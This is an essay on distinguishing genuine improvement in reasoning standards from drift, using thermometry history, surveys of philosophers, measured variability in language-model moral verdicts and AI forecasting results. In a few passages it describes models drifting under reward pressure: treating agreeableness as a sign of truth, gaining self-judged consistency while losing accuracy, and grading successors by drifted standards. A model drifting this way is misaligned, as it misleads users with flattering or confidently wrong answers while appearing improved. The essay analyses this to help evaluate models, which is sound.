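# Telling genuine improvement in reasoning standards from mere drift

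## What improvement means when there is no fixed yardstick

A reasoning standard is a rule or weighting that a reasoner uses to decide what counts as a good argument or good evidence. For example, some doctors trust a randomised trial over their memory of their own patients, and some philosophers reject an otherwise attractive moral theory because it approves of something monstrous in one imagined case. People revise their standards over a lifetime, disciplines revise theirs over generations, and retraining can change an AI model's standards. Each such change raises the question of whether the reasoner now reasons better or merely differently.

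A change of standard differs from a change of opinion. Suppose a doctor stops prescribing a drug because a new trial found it useless. She has changed her opinion of the drug by applying a standard she already held, which is to believe the trials. Suppose instead that she stops because she has come to think trials in general deserve less trust than bedside experience. She has learned nothing new about the drug, and her opinions of many other drugs are now open to revision too. The practical test for a change of standard is therefore whether her verdicts, meaning the judgements she reaches on particular cases, arguments or episodes by applying a standard, change while the evidence stays the same.

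A change in a reasoner's standards is an improvement if it makes the reasoner better at achieving the aim of the inquiry. It is drift if it happens for some reason other than serving that aim better. Some drift is random. For example, a student who reads two books in a different order, or a model trained on the same examples in a different order, may end up with slightly different habits of weighing evidence. Other drift comes from pressure in a particular direction. A model that people reward for answers they like may come to treat agreeableness as a sign of truth, and graduate students pick up whatever style of argument is getting people hired. Random drift spreads reasoners' standards apart, but a shared pressure moves them in the same direction, which from outside looks a lot like a shared discovery.

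Persuasiveness is the hardest of these pressures to deal with, because good arguments persuade too. The forum post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI philosophy with the mangled hands of early image generators. One suggestion in the discussion under it is to train a model purely to persuade, then find a way to subtract what that training changed, to weaken persuasion techniques that are not valid reasoning. But training for persuasion would probably strengthen valid reasoning as well, so the subtraction would remove both.

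Someone who follows fashion can also arrive at a better standard by luck. The new standard is an improvement, even though the person drifted into it. How the change came about still matters, because luck gives no reason to expect the next change to be an improvement too.

### The circle, and a way out of it

A reasoner needs some standard by which to test a new one. If the reasoner uses the new standard itself, a pass means little. If the reasoner uses the old one, every departure from it looks like a loss. A third standard would also need to be justified. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the general problem the problem of the criterion. To sort true appearances from false ones, a person needs a procedure, but to know that the procedure is good, the person must already know which appearances are true. Catherine Elgin, in *Iterative Explication*, quotes his conclusion that "we can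 deal with the problem only by begging the question".

Thermometer makers improved their instruments without a true thermometer to check them against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains how in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes go through the argument with the original figures. This history is a useful corrective to the common view that science has clear standards for recognising an advance, while fields such as philosophy lack them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) opens with that contrast.

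Temperature measurement started from bodily sensation. People agreed that summer is warmer than winter but disagreed about many other cases. According to Elgin, investigators set aside the disputed cases, along with informants who consistently disagreed with everyone else, and ordered the clear cases from cold to hot. Then they built thermoscopes, which are tubes of liquid with no numbered scale. They trusted these devices because the liquid rose and fell with warmth as expected in the clear cases.

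Once people trusted thermoscopes, they used them to overrule sensation. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to the same lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The fluid in a thermoscope stands at the same height throughout the basin, and everyone trusts the thermoscope over their hands. Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a later standard has to agree with the earlier one well enough, but may contradict it where there is good reason to trust the later one more.

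A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Newton used melting snow and blood heat, and Halley used deep caves and boiling alcohol. A thermoscope, which has no numerical scale, was good enough to check such points, since the liquid only had to return to the same mark. Even water did not always boil at the same temperature. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, and the water then boiled at 112.2°C under ordinary pressure.

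The problem was worse between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C. Deciding which was right requires the law relating the liquid's expansion to temperature, but testing that law requires knowing the true temperature, which is what is in dispute.

Henri Victor Regnault, the French experimenter whose results appeared in 1847, got round this problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. He called this test comparability. A real quantity cannot have two values in the same place at the same time, so if thermometers of one type disagree, that type cannot be giving true temperatures, whatever those are. When his air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another read 354°C, according to the NYU notes. Thermometers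 containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes this result as consistency rather than proof of correctness.

Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, even though he had just discredited them. This was legitimate because the tubes held little air, mercury and air thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100°C, and the test depended only on whether the final readings matched.

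Chang calls this whole pattern epistemic iteration, meaning "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", that serve some goal of inquiry. His example is a pair of scratched glasses through which he can still see the scratches. Elgin gives Chisholm a similar answer. The criterion that tests one batch of verdicts is not itself tested by that batch, so the process can advance without being circular.

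That shows that improvement is possible without an outside yardstick, but not that it is guaranteed. Two types of thermometer might each have passed Regnault's test and still differed from each other, or no type might have passed. As Chang admits, the principle that a quantity has a single value rests on neither logic nor experiment. He also gives up on truth as the measure of progress because he thinks nobody can use it as a criterion. NYU quotes his alternative, which defines progress as a gain in any feature that people generally recognise as an epistemic virtue, such as accuracy, scope or simplicity.

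### Where philosophy differs from thermometry

Elgin thinks philosophers iterate in the same way, refining standards of evidence as well as concepts. Her main example is John Locke on what makes someone the same person over time. Locke tried sameness of body, then of soul, then of living organism, and settled on continuity of consciousness. He rejected sameness of soul because, if souls migrate, Socrates and Cesare Borgia might be the same person, which nobody will accept. Each failure added to the clear cases that the next criterion had to fit.

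She concedes that philosophers cannot build a device like the thermoscope. They have to rely on clear cases instead, and those cases come from the same intuitions that are under examination. She requires a usable criterion of "better" to give the same verdict when someone applies it twice, to be usable by several people, and to produce results that they find plausible. These requirements are sensible but weak, since a rule of always preferring the shorter argument would meet most of them.

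Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, accepts Chang's history but thinks successful measurement does reach facts about the world, because different methods, based on different theories, arrive at the same precise number. Jean Perrin got Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance, from the jiggling of particles in a fluid, and Robert Millikan got a similar value from the charge on oil drops. Such agreement is hard to produce unless there is a real quantity to measure. Philosophical verdicts also lack this kind of support, because they are usually just yes, no or it depends, and two reasoners can agree that closely just because they had similar upbringings.

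The lecture notes compare iteration to Newton's method for finding where a function *f* equals zero. One starts with a guess *x*ₙ and computes the next as *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *f*(*x*ₙ)/*f*′(*x*ₙ), where *f*′ is the slope. A rough first guess often leads to the answer, though from some starting points the sequence diverges. A mathematician can put the current guess into *f* and see how far the result is from zero, and Regnault could measure in degrees how much his instruments disagreed. The comparison is too generous to philosophy because philosophers have no such measure.

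People without a fixed yardstick still have a procedure, which they hope will lead to reflective equilibrium, the state in which principles and verdicts on cases fit each other after both have been adjusted. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the usual back-and-forth. A philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, then meets a case in which someone has good grounds and a true belief but is right only by luck. Most people feel that this is not knowledge, so the philosopher has to either revise the definition or reject the intuition. Intuitions carry substantial but limited weight, and the simplicity of the principles counts too. How much weight each gets is a reasoning standard in the sense defined above. Two people can therefore start with the same intuitions, weigh them differently and reach different equilibria, and reaching equilibrium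 does not show whose weights were better.

### What the inquiry aims at

The definition of improvement leaves the aim open, and writers on AI and philosophy disagree about what the aim should be. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog assumes that philosophical questions have right answers, and estimates a roughly 60% chance that an AI could, in principle, answer the important moral questions correctly. If there are right answers, a better standard is one that yields more truths and fewer errors, as in astronomy, even if nobody likes it.

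Carlsmith suspects that some philosophy, especially ethics, is contingently human. For example, people might extend their existing moral practices in several ways to decide whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Even if no fact singles out one of those ways as correct, they might still care a good deal that the extension is their own. He therefore aims for the philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and says that teaching it to an AI may be closer to acculturation than to teaching science. He allows that this philosophy may also be true in some absolute sense. On his account, standards improve when they move towards what those people would endorse, so adopting a standard that a brilliant alien would adopt could count as drift. He grants that different humans may reach different conclusions on reflection, so one also has to say whose endorsement is meant.

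Bentham's Bulldog replies that if moral truth consists of facts about human attitudes, AIs will find it more easily, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. This seems too quick, because nobody has carried out the ideal reflection, and a survey of what people care about today doesn't measure what they would care about after such reflection.

This disagreement affects how a reasoner should treat intuitions. If correct answers exist independently of human attitudes, intuitions are instruments for finding them, and a reasoner should recalibrate or discard the bad ones. If the target is what people would endorse, intuitions are also part of what is being measured, so discarding them is riskier, though people might approve of it on reflection.

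### Why AI makes the question pressing

Neither aim comes with much feedback. Carlsmith observes that forecasters can grade old or short-range predictions, whereas philosophers never get that kind of empirical feedback, and a consensus among them is not ground truth. Philosophical errors are also harder to spot than a six-fingered hand in an AI-generated image. The discussion under *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* raises the worry that AIs might seem to get better at philosophy without really doing so, and that many more people would then trust them.

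A model's standards can change with each version, and developers release new versions several times a year. Each revision changes every copy at once, so no older generation of colleagues remains to object. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which human philosophers grade an AI's philosophical skill, that AI grades its successor, and so on. If one AI's standards drift, it will grade the next AI by those drifted standards.

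Without a fixed yardstick, people rely on markers, which are observable features of a change that they offer as evidence of improvement. A marker is useful only to the extent that it would appear more often after improvement than after drift alone. One marker is predictive success, a better record on checkable questions, which are those that observation, proof or a later event can settle. A second is convergence, in which reasoners who started from different places arrive at the same standard or the same verdicts. A third is agreement with accepted past verdicts, which means that the new standard still gets right the old cases that nearly everyone regards as settled. A fourth is endorsement by the earlier self, in which the reasoner as it was before the change would approve of the new standard after seeing it and the reasons for it. A fifth is the solution of stuck problems, which users of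 the old standard recognised as their own and repeatedly failed to solve.

Suppose a developer asks every version of a model the same 200 philosophical questions. Version A gives much weight to intuitions about cases. The developer then lets the model revise its own guidelines for reasoning, and the resulting version B discounts those intuitions in favour of simplicity. One question is whether breaking a promise to someone who has died wrongs anybody. Version A answers yes because almost everyone feels that it does, while version B answers no because the principle that only the living can be wronged handles the cases with fewer exceptions. Between the two versions, 46 of the 200 answers change.

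Version B will produce a fluent defence of its new guidelines whether the change was improvement or drift. Chang's epistemic virtues include simplicity, so judging by them would credit version B for the preference for simplicity that is in question. Elgin's clear cases are also hard to use, because they are largely the intuitions that version B now discounts. The figure of 46 means little until the developer knows how many answers would have changed if version A had taken the test twice.

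## Recording the change and saying what drift would look like

The developer has to record the old standard and the verdicts it yields before the revision, because some of the evidence disappears once version B replaces version A. Verdicts on well-chosen cases are a better record than a copy of version A's guidelines, since a model may not follow its guidelines, just as a doctor may say she goes by the clinical trials and then prescribe from memory. To find out how much weight version A gives intuition against simplicity, the developer needs plenty of questions on which the two favour different answers, such as the one about the promise to the dead, and should note in advance which answer intuition favours and which simplicity favours. It also helps to include questions on which they agree. If those answers change too, something other than the intended weighting has probably changed.

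The second step is to keep the earlier version runnable, with its instructions and settings. Once version B has answered, someone will think of a new question that would show what changed, and only a working copy of version A can answer it. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed the worldviews of eight models in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They couldn't run one of their safety tests on Qwen3 235B, which they reached through an online service, because it was retired on 9 October 2026. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so a person's dated writings have to serve as the record. These are more reliable than memory, because people tend to remember their old reasons in light of their new ones.

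Third, the developer should fix the questions and the scoring before seeing any of version B's answers. If the developer instead looks through twenty independent features of those answers, each with a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The scoring rules also have to specify details such as whether a move from "yes" to "it depends" counts as a flip.

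### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

The fourth step is to measure ordinary variation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Wording and order also affect the answers, as they do for people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether models are more sensitive to them than humans are.

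The most detailed measurements come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned blame by choosing from a fixed set of verdicts. Each model judged every original post three times, then judged rewritten versions with the same conflict. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail such as the weather, while others retold the story from a different point of view. On a smaller set of posts, the researchers changed only how they asked for the verdict.

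| What changed | Verdicts that flipped, average | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs) | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
| Trivial details of the story | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Point of view of the story | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% | 47–69% |

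The system prompt is the standing text a model receives before the user's message. Moving the same instructions there changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though it added no moral information. A developer who tests version A with one layout and version B with another could therefore find a large "change of standard" caused entirely by the layout.

Trivial edits may have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they change verdicts no more than rerunning the model does. Their 8.3% figure for reruns is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, and two runs disagree less often than that. If every split was two against one, the rate for a pair of runs would be about 5.5%. Flips are also more common in hard cases. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that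 blamed the other party. Philosophical test questions are mostly hard cases, so a noise rate measured on easy questions will be too low for them.

Newer models' answers also vary from run to run. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked each model they tested 42 questions on topics such as free will and the source of morality, ten times each, shuffling the options every time. On average, two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions, while runs of two different models differed on 22%. So asking one model twice produced more than half as much disagreement as asking two different models. The rate for a single model ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a developer cannot rely on a figure measured on someone else's model.

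Rerunning the same question many times will not reveal a steady bias towards one form of answer, such as "yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas, using about 1.35 million calls. One of its methods is to ask the model both whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes the action. Let *p*₊ be how often the model supports the action when "yes" is the supportive answer, and *p*₋ how often it does so when "no" is. Then *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 estimates the model's stance, and *p*₊ − *p*₋ estimates its bias towards "yes". A model that supports the action 90% of the time when "yes" is the supportive answer and 30% when "no" is has a mild stance of 0.2 and a bias of 0.6.

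With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, mostly a pull towards the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on this check, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and varied the wording and order separately, Luna had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question.

If versions A and B share such a bias, it does little harm to the comparison. But if retraining changes the bias, a new tendency to say yes looks like a new moral outlook. One remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record which side the answer took. Huang did this with judges from two model families, and the judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

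### Is the change from version A to version B real?

Suppose the developer runs version A twice on the 200 questions, with identical wording and settings, and the two runs differ on 22 of them, or 11%. Versions A and B differ on 46, or 23%. The simplest test treats the two sets of flips as independent. The pooled flip rate is (22 + 46)/400 = 0.17, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.17 × 0.83 × 2/200), or about 0.038. The difference is 0.12, so *z*, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 3.2. If both comparisons had the same underlying flip rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 700 attempts.

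The flips are not independent, because both comparisons use the same questions and a finely balanced one may flip in both. McNemar's test for paired results allows for this. If *k* questions flip in both comparisons, then *z* = (46 − 22)/√(46 + 22 − 2*k*). The overlap *k* can be anything from 0 to 22, which puts *z* between 2.9 and 4.9, so the change is statistically significant whatever the overlap.

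The two versions might still differ more often only because version B answers more erratically than version A, without having a new standard. The developer should therefore run version B twice as well, and look at which way the answers moved. Erratic answers should move in both directions. A shift of weight from intuition to simplicity should mostly move answers from the one intuition favours to the one simplicity favours, which is why those answers were worth noting in advance.

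None of this shows whether version B reasons better. A version trained to flatter its users, or one that had learned to prefer the shorter answer, could also differ from version A on 46 questions. Asking 2,000 questions instead of 200 would make the developer more certain that something had changed, but no more certain whether the change was an improvement.

### Null models and likelihood ratios

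The developer next needs to compare version B with what drift would have produced. This requires a null model, which describes what one would observe if the change were only drift or chance. The rerun of version A provides a null model for chance, and version B outperformed it. A null model for drift is harder to build because it depends on what might have caused the drift. The fifth step is therefore to list the pressures that could have changed the model without improving anything.

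Several causes of drift are plausible in this case. If people chose among drafts of the new guidelines, the model may have moved towards what those people like. If the model revised the guidelines itself, it may have favoured simple principles because they are easier to state and defend in writing, whether or not they are more often right. Some of the change may also be random.

A recent experiment shows one such pressure. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model also judged its own arguments, and the training rewarded the ones it judged better. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also improve the model's judgment.

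Training improved the model by one measure. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options in ambiguous moral scenarios, the trained model changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the copy saved before training. But it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story (44.0% against 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% against 5.2%). On a test of picking the right moral for a fable, the only test with clear right answers, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training had also taught it to write "must" and "should" more and "because" less. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the rate of verdict changes from reordering to 2.1%. This was one small model, and the drop on fables was modest, but a developer who looked only at consistency would have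 reported an improvement.

The likelihood ratio measures how misleading a marker can be. It is the probability of the observation if there was improvement, divided by its probability if there was only drift. Multiplying the prior odds of improvement by this ratio gives the updated odds. Version B's fluent defence of its new guidelines has a ratio of about 1, so it should barely change the odds.

The list of pressures matters because it determines the denominator of the ratio. Suppose 80% of genuine improvements would make a model's verdicts steadier under reordering, but only 10% of random changes would. If random change is the only rival explanation, the ratio is 8, and someone who started at even odds should end up about 89% confident of improvement. Now suppose that a reward for sounding decisive is an equally likely rival, and that it would produce the same steadiness 70% of the time.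 Steadier verdicts would then appear in (10% + 70%)/2 = 40% of drift cases, so the ratio drops to 2 and the confidence to 67%, though the observation is the same. On the same figures, verdicts that did not become steadier would count against improvement, because the ratio would be 20% to 60%, or one third.

These invented percentages are the weakest part of the method. The developer can estimate how often drift produces the marker by training several copies of version A under pressures that nobody would call improvement, such as a reward for pleasing raters, and counting how many copies show it. A handful of copies gives only a rough estimate, but that may be enough to show that a marker that seemed impressive is common among drifted models. Measures of similarity between models' internal representations need the same kind of comparison. Combining the ratios from several markers is also difficult,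 because the markers may not be independent.

### Philosophers in 2009 and 2020

Most changes in human standards come with no saved copies and no null model. The PhilPapers Surveys of professional philosophers are about as good a record as exists, and even they leave much unclear. The organisers asked philosophers the same 30 questions in 2009 and 2020. They compared the answers of 931 people from 99 departments in 2009 with those of 648 people from a similar set of departments in 2020. They measure change by the swing, which for a question with two answers is half the change in the gap in support between them.

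Invariantism, the view that what it takes to "know" something does not vary with the conversational context, lost 7.5 percentage points, the largest swing. Contextualism, which says it does vary, gained 5.1. Non-classical logic gained 6.7, and externalism about moral motivation, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it, gained 4.4.

Opinion on Newcomb's problem hardly changed. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone, and you can also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Support for taking both boxes went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and support for taking only the closed one went from 21.3% to 20.1%. The lead for taking both therefore grew by one point, a swing of half a point.

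A department's views can change without anybody changing their mind, because people retire and others replace them. The organisers therefore looked separately at people who answered in both years. Belief in a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience, rose in the departments from 71.1% to 74.8% but fell among those individuals from 73.9% to 71.5%, so the rise must have come from a change in who was answering. The same individuals moved away from invariantism by 5.4 points, so changes of mind probably account for a good part of that shift. Their swing on Newcomb's problem was zero, and most of their other swings were under 2 points. These are net figures, so people who changed their minds in opposite directions cancel out. The comparison also has no equivalent of running version A twice, so it cannot separate a settled change of view from ordinary wavering.

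Even when the same people answer twice, a shift in their answers may come from a change in the questionnaire. The largest such shift was 5.9 points, on the trolley problem, towards not switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. The 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people. Among those who picked a side on the trolley case, 89.2% favoured switching if they saw that case first, but only 77.5% did if they saw the footbridge case first. If half the respondents saw the footbridge case first, the order alone would lower support for switching by about 6 points. Among people who answered in both years, support fell from about 92% to 86% of those who picked a side, also 6 points. The match may be partly luck, since the order figures come from a wider group, but it leaves little reason to think that philosophers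 changed their minds about the trolley problem.

The swing on logic has a similar weakness. Support for non-classical logic alone rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the swing came from a fall in support for classical logic, from 51.6% to 39.8%, as more people gave other answers. The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several options at once, and the comparison counts anyone who did so under "other". The organisers think this should not affect the relative standing of two answers. That would be right if both sides lost equal numbers of people, but the classical side had over three times as many to lose. If a fifth of each side had started ticking both, the result would have been a swing of about 3.6 points towards non-classical logic without anyone changing their mind.

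The move towards contextualism survives these checks better, but its cause is still unclear. Philosophers may have met better arguments and judged them by their old standards, started to give more weight to how people ordinarily talk about knowledge, or followed colleagues whose work was in fashion. The survey recorded their verdicts but not how much weight they gave to different considerations. In 2020 the organisers did ask which methods of philosophy are most useful or important, and 49.5% of respondents included intuition-based philosophy while 29.0% rejected it. That is close to a direct record of a reasoning standard, but the 2009 survey did not include the question.

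## Predictive success: testing the new standard on questions that can be checked

Suppose version B, which gives more weight to simplicity and less to intuition, predicts elections, court rulings and experimental results better than version A does. That would be some reason to trust B on questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether breaking a promise to a dead person wrongs anybody. People already trust each other in this way. They take a doctor's opinion seriously about an illness that no test can confirm if the doctor's other diagnoses have usually turned out right.

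This argument works only if the new standard does better on checkable questions and that success carries over to questions nobody can check. A developer can measure the success, though this takes more care than one might expect. It is much harder to establish whether the success carries over.

### Rules of method as claims about what works

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan thought that people can test rules of reasoning much as they test any other claim about what works, a view he called normative naturalism. Freedman (2006) explains in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* that Laudan took "one ought to do x" to be short for "if one's goal is y, then one ought to do x". His example is Karl Popper's advice to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. Laudan rewrites it as advice for people who want risky theories,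 which observation could easily prove wrong. Whether avoiding ad hoc hypotheses leads to riskier theories is a question of fact. Laudan looked to past episodes of science for evidence, but a record of forecasts can also provide it.

Tournaments for forecasting bots now supply such records. The forecasting website Metaculus surveyed people who built bots for its autumn 2025 tournament, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises the answers. Among the prize-winners, 40% of the top 15 said they rigorously calculated base rates (how often similar events happened in the past), compared with 7% of the bottom half. This is weak evidence for the rule that anyone who wants accurate forecasts should work out base rates. The survey had 39 respondents and covered many practices, and builders who calculate base rates are probably careful in other ways too.

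Winners who capped their bots' most extreme probabilities also tended to place higher, probably because a bot that misreads one question and answers with near certainty can lose a season's gains. Capping therefore helps an error-prone bot score well in a tournament, but it is no guide to how to weigh intuition against simplicity. A version that had only learned to cap its forecasts could still look like a better reasoner.

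Laudan makes every rule depend on an aim, and he thought the aims of science had also changed over time. He did propose one limit, that it is irrational to pursue an aim one believes to be unreachable. Freedman replies that a consistent naturalist can take that principle only from what scientists actually do, so it may change too. She accepts that this leads to a kind of relativism, but not that it ends questions about whether scientists are rational.

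A more practical problem with using this method in philosophy is that nobody can count how often trusting intuitions has led to the moral truth, or to what people would endorse on reflection. Testing a rule by its record means knowing how often following it achieved the aim, so the record has to come from another subject, where successes can be counted.

### Shulman's proposal

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes how Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, proposes to borrow such a record. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much they trust intuitions, whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, how much they value simplicity over matching every data point, and how they extend lessons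 from observation to subjects that can't be observed.

All the AIs would then answer questions in mathematics, the physical sciences, forecasting and other fields where people can verify the answers. The developers would put the unverifiable questions to the AI whose constitution did best. In a variant, they would combine the views of several top performers, hoping that their errors cancel out.

This plan relies on results, such as those of elections, that don't depend on anyone's taste in arguments, unlike the plan in which each AI grades its successor's philosophy. A developer can try it on a small scale without waiting for superintelligence, since versions A and B already amount to two constitutions.

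### Does success carry over?

Two standards can give the same answer to every question in a test and still give different answers to philosophical questions. Suppose versions A and B of a standard both answer yes-or-no questions by adding up points for evidence, intuition and simplicity, with positive points favouring "yes". Version A counts intuition double, and version B counts simplicity double.

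| Question | Evidence | Intuition | Simplicity | Version A's total | Version B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this bridge hold a 40-tonne lorry? | +10 | −1 | −1 | +7 | +7 |
| Does breaking a promise to the dead wrong anybody? | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Will the new party win seats next year? | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The evidence on the bridge question is so strong that the weights make no difference. Both versions would get the same score on a test of 10,000 such questions and still disagree about the promise, where there is no such evidence. The election question can distinguish them because the evidence is thin when they answer and the result can be checked later. A developer comparing standards therefore learns more from hard forecasts than from a physics exam.

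Even the hardest forecasts would not reveal some differences between standards. A version C that used version B's weights on everything except ethics, where it used version A's, would answer every checkable question just as version B does. People's standards also vary by subject. Many physicists prize simplicity in a theory of gravity but distrust it in a theory of how to bring up children.

A preference for simplicity that works in forecasting may not work in ethics. Simplicity helps in forecasting partly because a complicated explanation can fit accidents of the past that will not happen again. Whether it helps in ethics depends on whether the moral truth is simple, and we cannot learn that from election results. If the aim is instead to find what people would endorse on reflection, their considered values may be complicated.

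Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI, doubts more broadly that the same AI techniques will suit both science and philosophy. He argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that they seem to make progress in the two by quite different methods, so it would be surprising if the same techniques worked for both. One answer is that intelligence and careful thinking help with everything, and that Dai himself is good at both technical work and philosophy. Dai replies that many cryptographers are intelligent and careful but not particularly good at philosophy. He suspects that philosophy needs something more, perhaps good philosophical intuitions. His evidence is anecdotal, and his opinion of who is a good philosopher depends on the standards in dispute. Even so, the burden of proof is on those who rely on skill in technical work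 carrying over to philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes much of this. Reasoning well about verifiable matters may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, and reasoning may never correct an AI that starts from the wrong moral intuitions. The essay's reply is that building a superintelligence might also give it accurate starting intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make that mistake. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if superb reasoning about everything else isn't enough reason to trust an AI on philosophy, it is hard to see what would be.

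The point about scale is good, but it covers the easy cases. People can recognise neglect of scale as an error because arithmetic exposes it. No similar check shows whether the intuition about promises to the dead is a bias or an insight. The winner of the contest also doesn't deserve full trust just because there is no perfect alternative. Developers could also examine whether its rules are plausible in their own right and allow for known differences between forecasting and ethics.

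Ethics also lacks the delayed feedback available in other hard-to-check subjects. Nobody can immediately check an argument that a powerful new AI system is safe to release, but Carlsmith points out that researchers can see how similar arguments turned out for lower-stakes systems. A standard that does well on those arguments has a track record on the same kind of question, which is impossible in ethics. Even so, Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy may be an extension of clear reasoning in general, perhaps with some rules of thumb that have worked elsewhere, such as favouring simple theories. If so, forecasting success is some evidence for a standard, especially in the parts of philosophy that depend more on logic and calibration than on moral starting points.

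### How well AI systems forecast

This matters in practice because AI systems have become very good forecasters. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

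ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a continuing test in which AI systems assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from datasets such as stock prices. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026.

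In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Such values could arise if the systems matched superforecasters, but also if they were slightly worse and the test was too small to show it. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

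Tournaments show a similar change. Metaculus pitted a team of top human forecasters against a team of the best bots in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans won all four, though one win was not statistically significant. On 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

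Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects complaints that many of the benchmark's questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Both complaints are reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined the market questions, on which forecasters receive the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A system can therefore get a respectable score by copying the price, in which case the score reflects the reasoning of the people in the market rather than its own.

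AI systems are now roughly as good as the best humans on ordinary short-range forecasting questions, but how well they do on other kinds of questions is more relevant here. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

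Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They may have made one big mistake that affected many related questions. Or the method that usually wins, starting from base rates and adjusting a little, may do worse on AI than reasoning from big ideas, which usually does badly. If so, the better standard depends on the subject, even among questions that can be checked, and ethics is much less like elections than AI progress is.

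### How forecasting tests mislead

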